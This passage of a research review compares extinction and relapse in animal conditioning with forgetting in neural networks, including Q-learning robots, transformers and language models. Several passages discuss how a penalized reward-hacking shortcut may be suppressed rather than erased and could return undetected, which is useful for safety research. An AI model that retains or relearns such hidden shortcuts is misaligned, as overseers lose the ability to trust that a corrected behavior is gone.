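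In two further experiments, gradual extinction sometimes led to more spontaneous recovery than standard extinction. In Experiment 5, this happened when rats learned the fear in one chamber and went through extinction in another. In Experiment 6, it happened when rats waited three weeks between learning and extinction. Rats that stayed in the same chamber or started extinction the next day showed the usual benefit of the gradual procedure.

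Kennedy and colleagues had based their predictions on a latent-state model by Cochran and Cisler, in which only a surprising outcome can start a new state. That model wrongly predicted that neither change would matter. Other latent-state theories allow a surprising room or date to contribute. Under these theories, a rat that meets a weaker shock in a new room starts a new state, and then has two states in which the tone predicts a shock. This explains the reversal well, but the explanation came after a specific version of the theory had failed. If any kind of change can start a new state, the theory needs a rule, set in advance, for how much each kind counts.

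None of this establishes that the original learning was erased. The experiments did not test the gradually extinguished rats in a new room after extinction or measure how fast they relearned the fear. Kennedy and colleagues also describe their result partly as interference, in which storing training and extinction together makes the original experience harder to retrieve. Interference would produce the same behavior in their tests while leaving more of the old learning in place than the arithmetic above implies.

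A developer could imitate the procedure by lowering the reward for a shortcut in steps instead of suddenly penalizing it. The rats' results suggest trying this soon after the shortcut appears, on the same kinds of prompt that earned the original reward. A network may not benefit, however, because ordinary training has no explicit step that compares possible states.

### Extinction soon after a reminder

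In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis gave animals an electroconvulsive shock to the brain a day after teaching them to fear a signal. The animals lost much of the fear, but only if they had briefly met the signal again just before the shock. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported a similar effect in 2000 with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The usual explanation is that retrieving a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain has stored it again, a process called reconsolidation.

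If a retrieved memory is unstable, extinction soon after retrieval might change the memory itself. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* describes a 2009 test of this idea in rats by Monfils and colleagues. The day after the rats learned to fear a tone, they heard it once without shock. After a gap of 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours, they heard 18 more tones as extinction training. When the gap was short, the fear did not return after a month, after fresh shocks or in a new context. It did return after standard extinction and after the longer gaps.

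The result is puzzling because the reminder is itself an extinction trial. Rats in the successful groups heard about as many tones as the others, and the main difference was a longer pause after the first. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains this by assuming that the rat keeps thinking about the reminder during the pause. The first unexpected absence of shock slightly weakens the old state's prediction of shock. The absence is then a little less surprising under the old state, so that state becomes more probable, and the next round of thinking weakens its prediction further. When extinction starts, the rat therefore attributes it to the old state. Without a pause there is no time for this process, and if the pause is too long, the prior favors a new state.

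This account predicts that distracting a rat during the pause will prevent the benefit, and that older and stronger memories will be harder to change. Some failures fit the second prediction, including one in which mice received the reminder 29 days after learning instead of one day. But the modelers added the repeated thinking to the theory as an assumption, and they chose a maximum of three rounds because it matched the data best.

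Another difficulty is that surprise may not be necessary. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* describes an experiment in which some rats received a shock with the reminder, so nothing unexpected happened. Whether the reminder was surprising did not change how later extinction affected relearning. An earlier experiment in the same article had failed to find the basic effect.

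### The human experiments and their replication

Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that the method works in people. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, one of which sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day, one group saw that square once without shock, as a reminder, and began extinction 10 minutes later. A second group began extinction six hours after the reminder, and a third had no reminder. The researchers measured fear by skin conductance, which rises as the fingers sweat. A day after extinction, fear had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. In a smaller follow-up a year later, the first group also resisted reinstatement.

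The report drew great interest because the procedure needs no drugs and might make the effects of exposure therapy last. Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes, and most changed some detail of the procedure, so a failure could be due to the change. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, closely copied the critical groups of the original experiment and registered their methods and analysis in advance. They tested 62 people with a reminder and 62 without, which gave them a 90 percent chance of detecting a benefit of the average size found in earlier human studies.

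Fear returned in both groups. From the last extinction trial to the first trial the next day, the skin response increased by 0.21 with the reminder and 0.16 without it. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Four new shocks also reinstated fear about equally, with increases of 0.22 and 0.21. The participants watched an episode of *The Simpsons* during the 10-minute break, which could have been distracting enough to prevent the effect. But Schiller's own group had published a procedure that included the episode, so this can't easily explain why the original experiment succeeded and the replication failed.

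The replication also exposed a problem with the original data. Human experiments of this kind usually exclude people who did not learn the fear or did not lose it in extinction. When Chalkia and colleagues applied the published criteria, they had to exclude far more people than the original report had. In 2018 Schiller and colleagues published a correction in which they reported testing 126 people, not 71, and explained that the experimenters had judged the recordings by eye. They had still included three people who failed the corrected criteria and excluded nine who met them.

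A companion article reanalyzed the original data and found that the apparent benefit depended heavily on these exclusions. Chambers and McIntosh (2020) introduced it as the first Verification Report in the journal *Cortex*, a type of article for checking published results in this way. Studies in this field often exclude many people, which can make the remaining sample unusual. The exclusions do not explain the failed replication, though, because Chalkia and colleagues used the same shock schedule and similar criteria, and excluded 97 people for not meeting them.

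Other evidence from people is mostly negative. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* reports a test in which 66 to 68 people learned to fear two signals and received a reminder of only one. Fear of both signals returned equally, as measured by skin conductance and pupil size. Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed spontaneous recovery in humans, conclude that only a minority of later studies have replicated the original finding. They also describe a few successes under narrow conditions, such as one in which two reminders worked but one or four did not.

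The newer paper *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* does report a benefit. In three studies with 57 to 79 adults, a reminder before extinction prevented fear from returning in a test shortly afterwards. This short-term effect was not limited to the signal used in the reminder, and it depended on normal activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggest that it has a different mechanism from the longer-lasting effect, so the finding adds little support for the original explanation.

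The results with rats also conflict. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* found no sign of extinction memory about three hours after rats received a reminder and extinction, although ordinary extinction was still effective then. Luyten and Beckers attempted a direct replication of the 2009 experiment, but it failed. In some other experiments, a reminder after extinction worked better than one before it, which contradicts the idea that the reminder works by making the memory unstable in time for extinction.

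A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found that the reminder had no significant benefit for fear in animals and a small to moderate one in people. But only three of the human studies had tested spontaneous recovery, and the reminder had prevented it in only one of them, the 2010 experiment. For learning about rewards, which is more relevant to a network trained on reward, the analysis found a large benefit in animals, but there were too few human studies to tell whether it holds in people.

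Defenders of the method often argue that failed experiments did not create the conditions that make the memory unstable. Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, are sympathetic to the theory but warn that this argument can make the theory unfalsifiable. If the only sign that a memory became unstable is that the treatment worked, every failure can be explained by saying the memory stayed stable. They call for a brain measurement that would show instability independently of behavior. Until there is one, the human evidence does not justify treating a reminder followed by extinction as a reliable way to prevent relapse, let alone concluding that the procedure erases fear.

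### Looking for erasure in the brain

Some of the best evidence for separate memories comes from drugs that block protein production. Medaka fish lost their fear of a signal when they received such a drug after a single presentation of it. When they received the drug after many presentations, their fear was strong the next day, as if they had lost the extinction instead. *The computational nature of memory modification* cites similar results in mice, rats and crabs. These opposite effects are hard to explain with a single association that only grows stronger or weaker. After an intermediate number of presentations, the drug affects neither memory, a state Vaverková and colleagues call limbo.

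Researchers can also mark the neurons that are active while an animal learns, then switch them off to test whether the memory depends on them, or on to test whether they are enough to produce the response. Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Memory persistence* and conclude that extinction adds an inhibitory memory rather than erasing the original one. Their argument rests largely on the return of the response, which could also happen if the original memory were partly erased. The marking experiments also show that, soon after learning, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold a memory that experimenters can activate with light but that ordinary reminders can't retrieve. An animal that no longer responds to any natural cue might therefore still have the memory.

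There is also evidence that extinction weakens some of the original connections. Learning strengthens synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* reports that extinction causes changes that resemble a reversal of this strengthening. The paper suggests that extinction probably updates the old memory as well as creating a new one, because of these changes and because responses usually return only in part. An and colleagues' finding that erasure becomes more prominent after repeated sessions also supports this view.

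The brain can also change an old memory after a reminder. Vaverková and colleagues describe experiments in which a retrieved fear memory became open to change only if neurons could break down existing proteins at their synapses. In other experiments, blocking the removal of certain receptors from the synapses at the time of the reminder prevented the memory from updating. These experiments show that old connections can change, but not that an ordinary extinction session changes enough of them to prevent relapse.

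Brain imaging in people is harder to interpret. When people remember that a signal is now safe, regions at the front of the brain appear to inhibit the amygdala, which is central to fear. In one study that Anderson and colleagues describe, the two areas were more strongly coupled after standard extinction than after a reminder followed by extinction, as expected if only standard extinction relied on inhibition. Other studies have also reported different brain activity after the two procedures. But several of these studies had 19 to 45 participants after considerable selection, and Chalkia and colleagues argue that they need replication in larger samples.

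It is still uncertain what would make the brain store extinction separately. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a large prediction error activates neurons in the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, which then prompt the hippocampus to recruit a new group of cells. In that case, gradually reducing the shock would not activate those neurons enough, so the old group of cells would keep learning. In *Enhancing fear extinction*, a commentary on the experiments, Trask and Ferrara (2024) name the neural mechanism as the next thing to test.

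Even drugs that seem to destroy a memory may only make it harder to retrieve. In one experiment, rats that received a reminder and then a drug that blocks protein production showed less fear a day later, but the fear was back after six days. In another, animals that received such a drug just after learning seemed to have lost the memory, yet responded again when given a second dose just before the test. The drug had apparently become part of the context, as a tranquilizer can.

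## A reinforcement-learning network that shows renewal

An experimenter can choose exactly which experiences an artificial network trains on in each round, but can't choose which experiences a rat's brain replays during extinction. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, used this control to reproduce ABA renewal in a simulated robot and find out what the renewal depended on. The robot learned from camera images and rewards, and its design did not specify which parts of an image were cues and which were context.

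The task came from a rat experiment by André and Manahan-Vaughan. The robot started at the foot of a T-shaped maze with seven positions. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 1 for reaching the end of either arm. During training, which lasted 300 trials under red light, it earned another 10 points at the left end. For the next 300 trials, the light was white and there was no extra reward. The light was red again for the final 300 trials, still without the extra reward.

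### Learning values and replaying experience

The robot used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Q(S, A) is the estimated value of taking action A in situation S. After every step it changes by

ΔQ(S, A) = α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where

- R is the reward for the step;
- S′ is the situation the step leads to, and max Q(S′, a) is the value of the best action available there;
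- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less;
- α is the learning rate.

The expression in brackets is again a prediction error. No action follows the last step of a trial, so the middle term drops out and the rule takes the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's, with R in place of λ.

If γ is 0.9, the last step to the left end earns 10 + 1 − 1 = 10, so its value climbs toward 10. The step before it earns −1 but leads to a situation worth 10, so its value approaches −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. One step earlier, the value approaches −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. When the extra reward stops, the last step earns 0, so its value falls toward 0 and the earlier values fall too.

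The robot saw each position as a strip of 30 colored pixels. A deep Q-network, which had four hidden layers of 64 units, turned the strip into a value for each possible move. In a small maze, a table could hold these values instead. The robot made the move with the highest value 70 percent of the time and a random move otherwise.

The program stored each experience (the image, the move, the reward and the next image) and trained the network on random batches from the store, a technique called experience replay. Once the store was full, each new experience replaced the oldest. Walther and colleagues compared a store of 5,000 experiences with one of 150. If a trial takes five steps, 5,000 experiences cover 1,000 trials, more than the whole session, while 150 cover only the last 30. With the large store, the network was therefore still training on rewarded left turns under red light when extinction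 under white light ended. The small store lost those experiences early in extinction.

### Renewal with a large store and none with a small one

Robots with either store learned to turn left. When the light turned white, those with the large store kept turning left for about 50 trials and then gradually stopped, so the original learning had carried over to the new light, as it does in rats. An earlier model by Redish and colleagues received an explicit label for the context. In some runs it changed its behavior on the first unrewarded trial, and in others it never showed extinction.

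When the red light returned, the robots with the large store went back to turning left. The renewal score in the table is the number of left turns in the first ten trials of the test divided by the number in the last ten trials of extinction, minus 1. A score of 0.59 means 59 percent more left turns.

| Subjects | Renewal score |
|---|---|
| Robots with 5,000 stored experiences | 0.59 |
| Robots with 150 stored experiences | −0.14 |
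| Untreated rats | 1.08 |
| Rats given a drug that disrupts plasticity in the hippocampus | 0.45 |

The drug reduced renewal in the rats without abolishing it, so the small store was the more drastic impairment.

To see how the network represented the two lights, Walther and colleagues took 1,000 images from each context and measured how far apart the resulting patterns of activity were in each layer. At the end of training under red light, red and white images were closer together in every hidden layer than in the input, because training had not required the network to distinguish them. By the end of extinction, the two upper hidden layers separated the images more widely than the input did. The network had learned that the color of the light mattered, much as Peschken and colleagues concluded that pigeons learn what their context is. The separation shrank again during the test, when a left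 turn earned nothing extra in either light. With the small store, the contexts stayed close together throughout.

In a second task, the robot earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 20 points whenever it stepped into a shock zone on the way. After about 100 trials, it reached the goal without entering the zone roughly 80 percent of the time. The shocks then stopped and the light changed, and by the end of extinction the robot went straight through the zone. When the original light returned, it avoided the zone again for a while, although there were still no shocks. Robots with the small store lost their avoidance faster and never regained it. Avoidance was the behavior that returned, so the task does not test whether a punished response returns.

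Renewal in this maze increased smoothly with the size of the store and became reliable once the store held more than 4,000 experiences. It also required 25 to 35 percent of moves to be random. A robot that explored less kept to its old detour, so its avoidance did not extinguish and could not renew. Avoidance likewise persists in a punished rat that never touches the lever.

Walther and colleagues also found ABC renewal in the T-maze, using mixtures of red and blue light as the third context. It was weaker than ABA renewal, and weaker still when the mixture contained less red. Both mixtures contained some red, so the result shows that renewal extends to contexts similar to the original one, but it is less informative about contexts that share nothing with it.

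### Why the old experiences mattered

The two-cue version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts ABA renewal without any replay, because the strength of the training room cannot change while the animal is somewhere else. The deep network had no separate weight for red light, and its upper layers responded similarly to red and white images, so training that lowered the value of a left turn under white light probably lowered it under red light too. With the large store, that drop would have caused new errors, because the batches included left turns worth 10 under red light and 0 under white light. The network could fit both only by making the value depend on the color.

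The network retained its original learning partly because, throughout extinction, it kept training on old records in which turning left under red light was rewarded. Walther and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus does something similar when it replays earlier experiences. If so, damaging the hippocampus before extinction should weaken renewal, but damaging it afterwards should have no effect.

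The animal evidence on both predictions is mixed. One drug given before extinction disrupted renewal, but two others that impair the hippocampus did not. Blocking one type of receptor after extinction had no effect, as predicted, yet lesions made after extinction abolished renewal. Walther and colleagues reply that the lesions were made within a day of extinction and may have interrupted replay that continues after the session. That is possible, but their simulation did not include this later replay.

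In *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, Kappel and Cheng (2025) obtained the same main result in a larger maze with 238 positions and more detailed images. Their robot trained for 200 trials under white light before extinction under blue light. It showed renewal when it replayed all its past experience but not when it replayed only the last five trials, although it learned the original task either way. The network without replay still represented the two lights somewhat differently, so a difference in representation was not enough to produce renewal.

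Renewal appeared even when the two lights differed only slightly. In that case, most of the network's neurons responded almost identically in both contexts, and only a few differed strongly. The upper layers contained no neurons that represented the context alone. If large models work the same way, a comparison of internal activity averaged across neurons could miss whatever suppresses a behavior.

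When the light stayed the same throughout, renewal disappeared. The store then held identical images with conflicting rewards, so the network could not predict the reward from the image. The same reasoning suggests that such a network would show little AAB renewal, because training and extinction both take place in A and the network cannot use the context to distinguish them. This inference matters for penalized proxies, whose training often resembles the AAB design.

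### Later training without the earlier data

If renewal requires continued training on the old rewarded experiences, later training that includes none of them should overwrite a behavior wherever the network treats old and new situations alike. A developer who penalizes a shortcut has no reason to keep rewarding old examples of it, so the shortcut would be more likely to be erased. This is an inference from simulated robots with small networks, and the experiments did not include a language model.

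*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports part of this. Networks first learned a rule of conduct from humans, then trained in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. Networks that replayed all their earlier experience broke the rule with a probability of at most 0.0001, both before and after the second phase. Without replay, the probability rose to 1.0, passing 0.99 within five exposures to each situation at all four learning rates tested.

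The reverse order is closer to the case of a penalized proxy. When networks with full replay had 2,000 rounds of task-only training first, they still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 rounds with humans, because replay had preserved part of the unwanted habit. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports a similar effect of store size in Q-learning. Small stores led to heavy, unstable forgetting, and larger ones reduced it.

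These two studies measured only whether the networks still showed the learned behavior, so some of the learning may have survived even when the behavior disappeared.

### When a single memory cannot recover

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) applies conditioning theory to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and proves that recovery is impossible under certain conditions. A transformer's attention layers relate each piece of text to earlier pieces, so the model can learn an association from its prompt without changing its weights. In a simplified version called linear attention, a single grid of numbers, S, holds all these associations. If k is the list of numbers that represents a cue, the response to the cue is kS.

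Architectures differ in how they update S when a cue k comes with an outcome v. In an extinction trial, v is 0. Qiao compared several rules, including these three, over ten trials with the outcome and ten without it.

| Rule | New value of S | Effect of the cue without the outcome | Response lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | S + kᵀv | None | 0% |
| Decay | γS + kᵀv | All associations fade equally | 18% |
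| Delta | S + βkᵀ(v − kS) | The association with that cue weakens | 97% |

Only the delta rule produces extinction tied to the cue, because only it includes a prediction error. This rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule in another notation. The Hebbian rule adds k times zero, so the weight doesn't change. Under the decay rule, the weight would have fallen by the same 18 percent even if the cue had never appeared.

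After a cue a has gone through extinction under the delta rule, each later update for a cue k adds some quantity times kᵀ to the memory, which changes the response to a by that quantity times a·k. The product a·k measures how much the two cues have in common. If they have nothing in common, a·k is zero and the response to a stays unchanged. A rat's extinguished fear does return after two weeks in its home cage, so either the rat must have more than a single memory of this kind, or something other than unrelated input must change that memory.

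Standard transformers use softmax attention, which keeps every earlier item in the prompt instead of merging them into one grid. Qiao trained small models with one or two layers and gave them an ABA test, using a context marker in the prompt instead of a room. Softmax models showed renewal of 38.8 percent with one layer and 43.8 percent with two, beyond the sum of the separate effects of cue and context. Of the 21 models with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no renewal beyond that sum. The softmax models still had the original pairings in the prompt, just as the robot with the large store still had its original rewards.

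Qiao's proof concerns memory within a prompt, and it requires later inputs to have nothing in common with the cue. When training changes a language model's weights, the old and new material usually have much in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that old learning can then come back without any replay of the old material. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of invented people, drawing the answers for each group from a separate half of a list. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

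In this account, the overlap between an old cue and a new one is close to a fixed, nonzero amount. At first, every new fact pushes the model toward the second half of the list, and the overlap carries this push to all the old facts. The model stops giving the old answers, although it still stores them. Once it has learned the new facts individually, a step that rescales the network's activity reverses the shared push. Subtracting that push removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

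The recovery was less general in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Old facts returned when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, but not when the new facts concerned real products. Removing a single direction from each weight update still restored most of the old facts in the real-product case. Training without the earlier data can therefore hide old learning for a long time before erasing it. However, Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, and a rewarded habit may behave differently.

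### Suppression in animals and standard networks

Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, write that an animal's extinguished behavior is "not unlearned nor forgotten, but suppressed", and that it returns quickly when the reward does. They consider this hard to reconcile with how standard networks train and behave. Gradient descent changes weights gradually and tends to overwrite earlier solutions, whereas the brain, on their account, has several learning systems that work at different speeds, including a hippocampus that stores an experience at once and replays it to the cortex later.

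The claim about animals goes further than the evidence, since extinction may erase part of the original learning. The claim about networks holds up better. The Q-networks with large replay stores suppressed a behavior and later showed it again, but replay is an addition inspired by the hippocampus, and renewal disappeared without it. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes another brain-inspired network, a model based on the cortex in which an association vanishes rapidly during extinction and then forms again faster than it did the first time. The results of Palit and colleagues are harder to fit into the contrast between animals and networks, because an ordinary transformer suppressed old facts and recovered some of them without any brain-inspired additions.

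*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts the classic learned-helplessness experiment to language models. In the original experiment, one dog could end a series of shocks, and its yoked partner received the same shocks but could not control them. Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One copy mostly earned reward for answering "B, then A" in a two-turn game, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task.

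The copies with control learned it faster in all eight pairs, averaging 4.02 percentage points higher over the course of learning. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, so only the link between answer and reward differed. The advantage was 8.67 points and appeared in all 16 pairs. Unlike the helpless dogs, the copies without control did not do noticeably worse than copies that had received no reward training.

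Schulz's result complicates one test for extinction, the speed of relearning, though Schulz did not test extinction itself. A model may relearn a penalized shortcut quickly only because its earlier rewards made it a faster learner in general, just as a rat may relearn quickly because it attends more to the signal. Measuring how quickly the model learns an unrelated task would help distinguish this from a shortcut that had partly survived.

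## Transformers that stop producing a behavior before they lose it

Most studies of forgetting in networks measure only whether a behavior still appears. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also measured what remained inside the network after the behavior disappeared. They taught a small transformer an artificial language, removed half of the language's rules, and continued training for up to ten million steps.

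### A language with half its rules removed

The language is a grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates each sequence as a tree. The top of the tree is one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols on the next level down, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels the bottom row has 16 symbols. The network receives only the bottom row. Each symbol has six possible replacement pairs, and the grammar picks one at random. The six pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from the bottom row.

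Each tree involves 15 choices of rule, so about 11 trillion sequences are possible. The network was trained to predict each next symbol in 128 million of them, far too few for memorization to work. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol on every level and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. On average, only one in 32,768 sequences from the original grammar uses none of the deleted rules.

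This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the network predicts text supplied to it. There was no penalty or reinforcement learning, and the deleted rules stopped appearing in the examples. The training also used no experience replay, so the network never saw the original grammar again during fine-tuning.

### What the network writes and what it can still read

Luo and colleagues measured behavior by generating 8,192 sequences from the network at each of many points in fine-tuning and working out which rules had produced them. At the start of fine-tuning, half of the choices used a deleted rule, as in the original grammar.

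To measure how the network represents the rules internally, they took a sequence that used only kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym. They then compared the network's activity on the two sequences just before the last prediction. The two patterns of activity should be nearly the same if the network still treats the pairs as synonyms, and their similarity was close to 1 after the original training. If the network lost the link between the synonyms, the similarity would fall to the level for pairs that stand for different symbols.

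Another test measured whether the network could still use the deleted rules to interpret context. In each test sequence, the last symbol and everything directly above it in the tree followed kept rules, while the rest of the tree followed only deleted ones. The network could therefore predict the last symbol well only if it could use the deleted rules to interpret the earlier symbols.

The share of deleted rules in the network's own writing quickly fell from one half to near zero on all four levels and stayed there. The similarity between synonyms remained close to 1 throughout this drop and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. For most of that time, the network could still read the rules it had stopped writing, since its predictions from contexts full of deleted rules stayed close to the best possible. These predictions got worse when the similarity fell.

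The network suppressed the deleted rules at the bottom of the tree first. The time to suppress them on level ℓ grew roughly as k to the power ℓ/2, where k is the number of rules left for each symbol. With k = 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. When the network originally learned the rules, each level from the second up took about six times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is faster because it reuses the hierarchy the network has already learned. They attribute the factor of 1.7 to the size of the first correction, which is smaller for rules higher in the tree because these have a weaker effect on any single symbol in the bottom row, but they acknowledge that this argument is strictly justified only for the lowest level.

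### Steady pressure and accumulated noise

The two speeds come from two ways weights can move. While the network still writes deleted rules, successive batches push the relevant weights in the same direction. Once it stops, the weights move mostly because of chance variation in which sequences a batch contains, so the direction changes from step to step.

Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard training method that rescales every update to roughly the size of the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If all the updates to a weight point the same way, it has moved by about ηt after t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance is only η√t. After 10,000 steps, the distance is 10,000η in the first case and 100η in the second. To move a weight by a distance D therefore takes

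- D/η steps under a steady push;
- (D/η)² steps under random pushes.

Halving the learning rate should thus double the time to suppression and quadruple the time until the representations are gone. Suppose these times are 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps at the original rate.

| Learning rate | Steps until the behavior stops | Steps until the representation is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 500 | 250,000 |
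| Original | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Halved | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |

A lower learning rate therefore widens the gap. It also means less damage by the time the behavior stops, because the random drift at that point is proportional to the square root of the learning rate η. Halving the rate should reduce this drift by about 29 percent, so fine-tuning at a lower rate should leave more of the old learning in place.

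The experimenters tested the prediction with three learning rates (η), the highest ten times the lowest. The three curves for the writing of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η, and those for similarity coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η². Neither set coincided under the other scaling.

In another test, training stopped pushing down any symbol that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely one. The model's rate of writing deleted rules then leveled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. Its representations of those rules still decayed along the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. If noise is the cause, any long training that doesn't use the deleted rules should also wear away their representations.

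The network stopped producing the behavior before losing it, which resembles the change from inhibition to erasure that An and colleagues reported in rats. But the cause may be quite different. The rats' additional training was further extinction, whereas the network lost its old representations at the same pace whether or not training continued to suppress the rules.

### Holding the weights in place or letting them shrink

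Two common additions to training changed the slow process without changing the fast one. One was weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a coefficient that the developer chooses. Alone, it would bring the weights close to zero in on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. If this time was shorter than the time the noise needed to remove the deleted rules, the network lost them sooner, and larger values of λ made it lose them sooner still.

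The other addition pulled each weight back toward its value before fine-tuning. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one prevented it for the entire run. But the network stopped writing deleted rules as quickly as it did without the pull, because this required only a small change in the weights. A developer who keeps a model close to its original weights, perhaps to protect its other abilities, may therefore preserve its capacity for an unwanted behavior indefinitely without seeing any sign of it.

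### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also tested relearning, which corresponds to rapid reacquisition in animals. They took the network from various points in fine-tuning, trained it on the original grammar again, and counted the steps until 45 percent of its choices used deleted rules. For comparison, they trained an untrained network on the same grammar.

When retraining started between the fast suppression of the behavior and the slow loss of its representations, the fine-tuned network relearned the upper three levels much faster than the untrained network learned them. When retraining started at the latest point, after the representations were gone, only the top level was still faster to relearn, and the other three took longer than they did from scratch.

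The relearning time started to grow well before the representations decayed. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable after they had practically vanished from the network's writing, so there was more and more suppression to undo. This resembles the extinction beyond zero that Pavlov described in dogs. On the bottom level, relearning was slower than learning from scratch at every starting point, even while the representations were intact, because an untrained network picks up those rules in very few steps. Slow relearning was a poor sign of erasure in punished rats, and it is a poor sign here as well. (These relearning times come from a single run of the experiment.)

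The closest thing to a renewal test gave a negative result. The experimenters gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, which included the deleted rules, and had it write the second half. Nearly every choice within the second half followed a kept rule. But the original grammar picks each rule independently, so a deleted rule in the first half had never signaled that more would follow. In renewal experiments with rats, the original room had been paired with food or shock. A cue that had reliably accompanied the deleted rules might have brought them back, but this experiment didn't include one.

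### English, French and Python

To see whether the same separation occurs with real text, Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its activity on ordinary French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two patterns of activity became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing the ability to distinguish meaningful French from shuffled words.

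Relearning slowed at around the same point. Models that had trained on English alone for up to 100 steps recovered their French almost immediately when they trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps, relearning French took almost as long as learning it did for a model that had only been trained on English. The results were similar when the models kept French instead, and when the languages were English and Turkish, which have much less structure in common.

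French was therefore hidden but intact for only a short time. One hundred steps amounted to 3.3 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or about a thousandth of the original training. In the artificial grammar, the corresponding interval lasted orders of magnitude more steps than suppression took. A developer can't assume that a suppressed behavior is gone, or that it will remain available for long.

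Results were weaker with larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on about 835,000 Python files converted to a single style of indentation or of inserting values into text. They report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases".

They leave reinforcement learning to future work, and the fast process could well be different there. In supervised fine-tuning, every example continues to favor the kept alternatives, even after the unwanted behavior has stopped. In reinforcement learning, a penalty can act only on responses the model produces. Once a penalized shortcut becomes very rare, there is little left to penalize, so suppression might stop at a shallower level. The slow drift should continue as long as training does, since it depends on noise in the updates and not on the penalty.

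### How much faster a network relearns

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) used a control that animal experiments usually lack to rule out general habits of attention as the source of faster relearning. The experiment used 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. For each fact, one copy of the model received the correct statement. A control copy received text about Myrorak and about zoridium, without linking the two. A third copy received a statement that Myrorak's element was something else. All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without replay, until the correct answers had become much less accessible.

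The copies that had once learned a fact relearned it in about 0.7 fewer updates than the control copies, or roughly 18 percent of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed to teach a comparable fact from scratch. Copies with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering that question did not explain the saving. The model's answers still showed some of the original knowledge when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

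Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found savings of similar size after what looked like complete forgetting. They used speech-recognition networks to model children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. They trained a network on German recordings, then switched it abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates on French, its accuracy on German was 25.9 percent, against 25.4 percent when the sound was replaced with shuffled input, so it was practically guessing from the preceding text. When training on German resumed, it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14 percent fewer steps than a network that had learned only French. It was also 13 percent faster than a network that had switched from English to French, which rules out a general benefit of having learned two languages as the explanation.

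The advantage depended mainly on the four lowest of the network's 12 encoder layers, which process basic features of sound. Plantinga and colleagues reduced the difference in relearning speed the most when they swapped these layers between the German-to-French network and the French-only one. The traces in these layers also stopped fading after about 15,000 updates of French, whereas the representations in Luo and colleagues' experiment eventually decayed. One likely reason is that the network still used much of what these layers had learned from German to process French, while nothing in the reduced grammar required the deleted rules.

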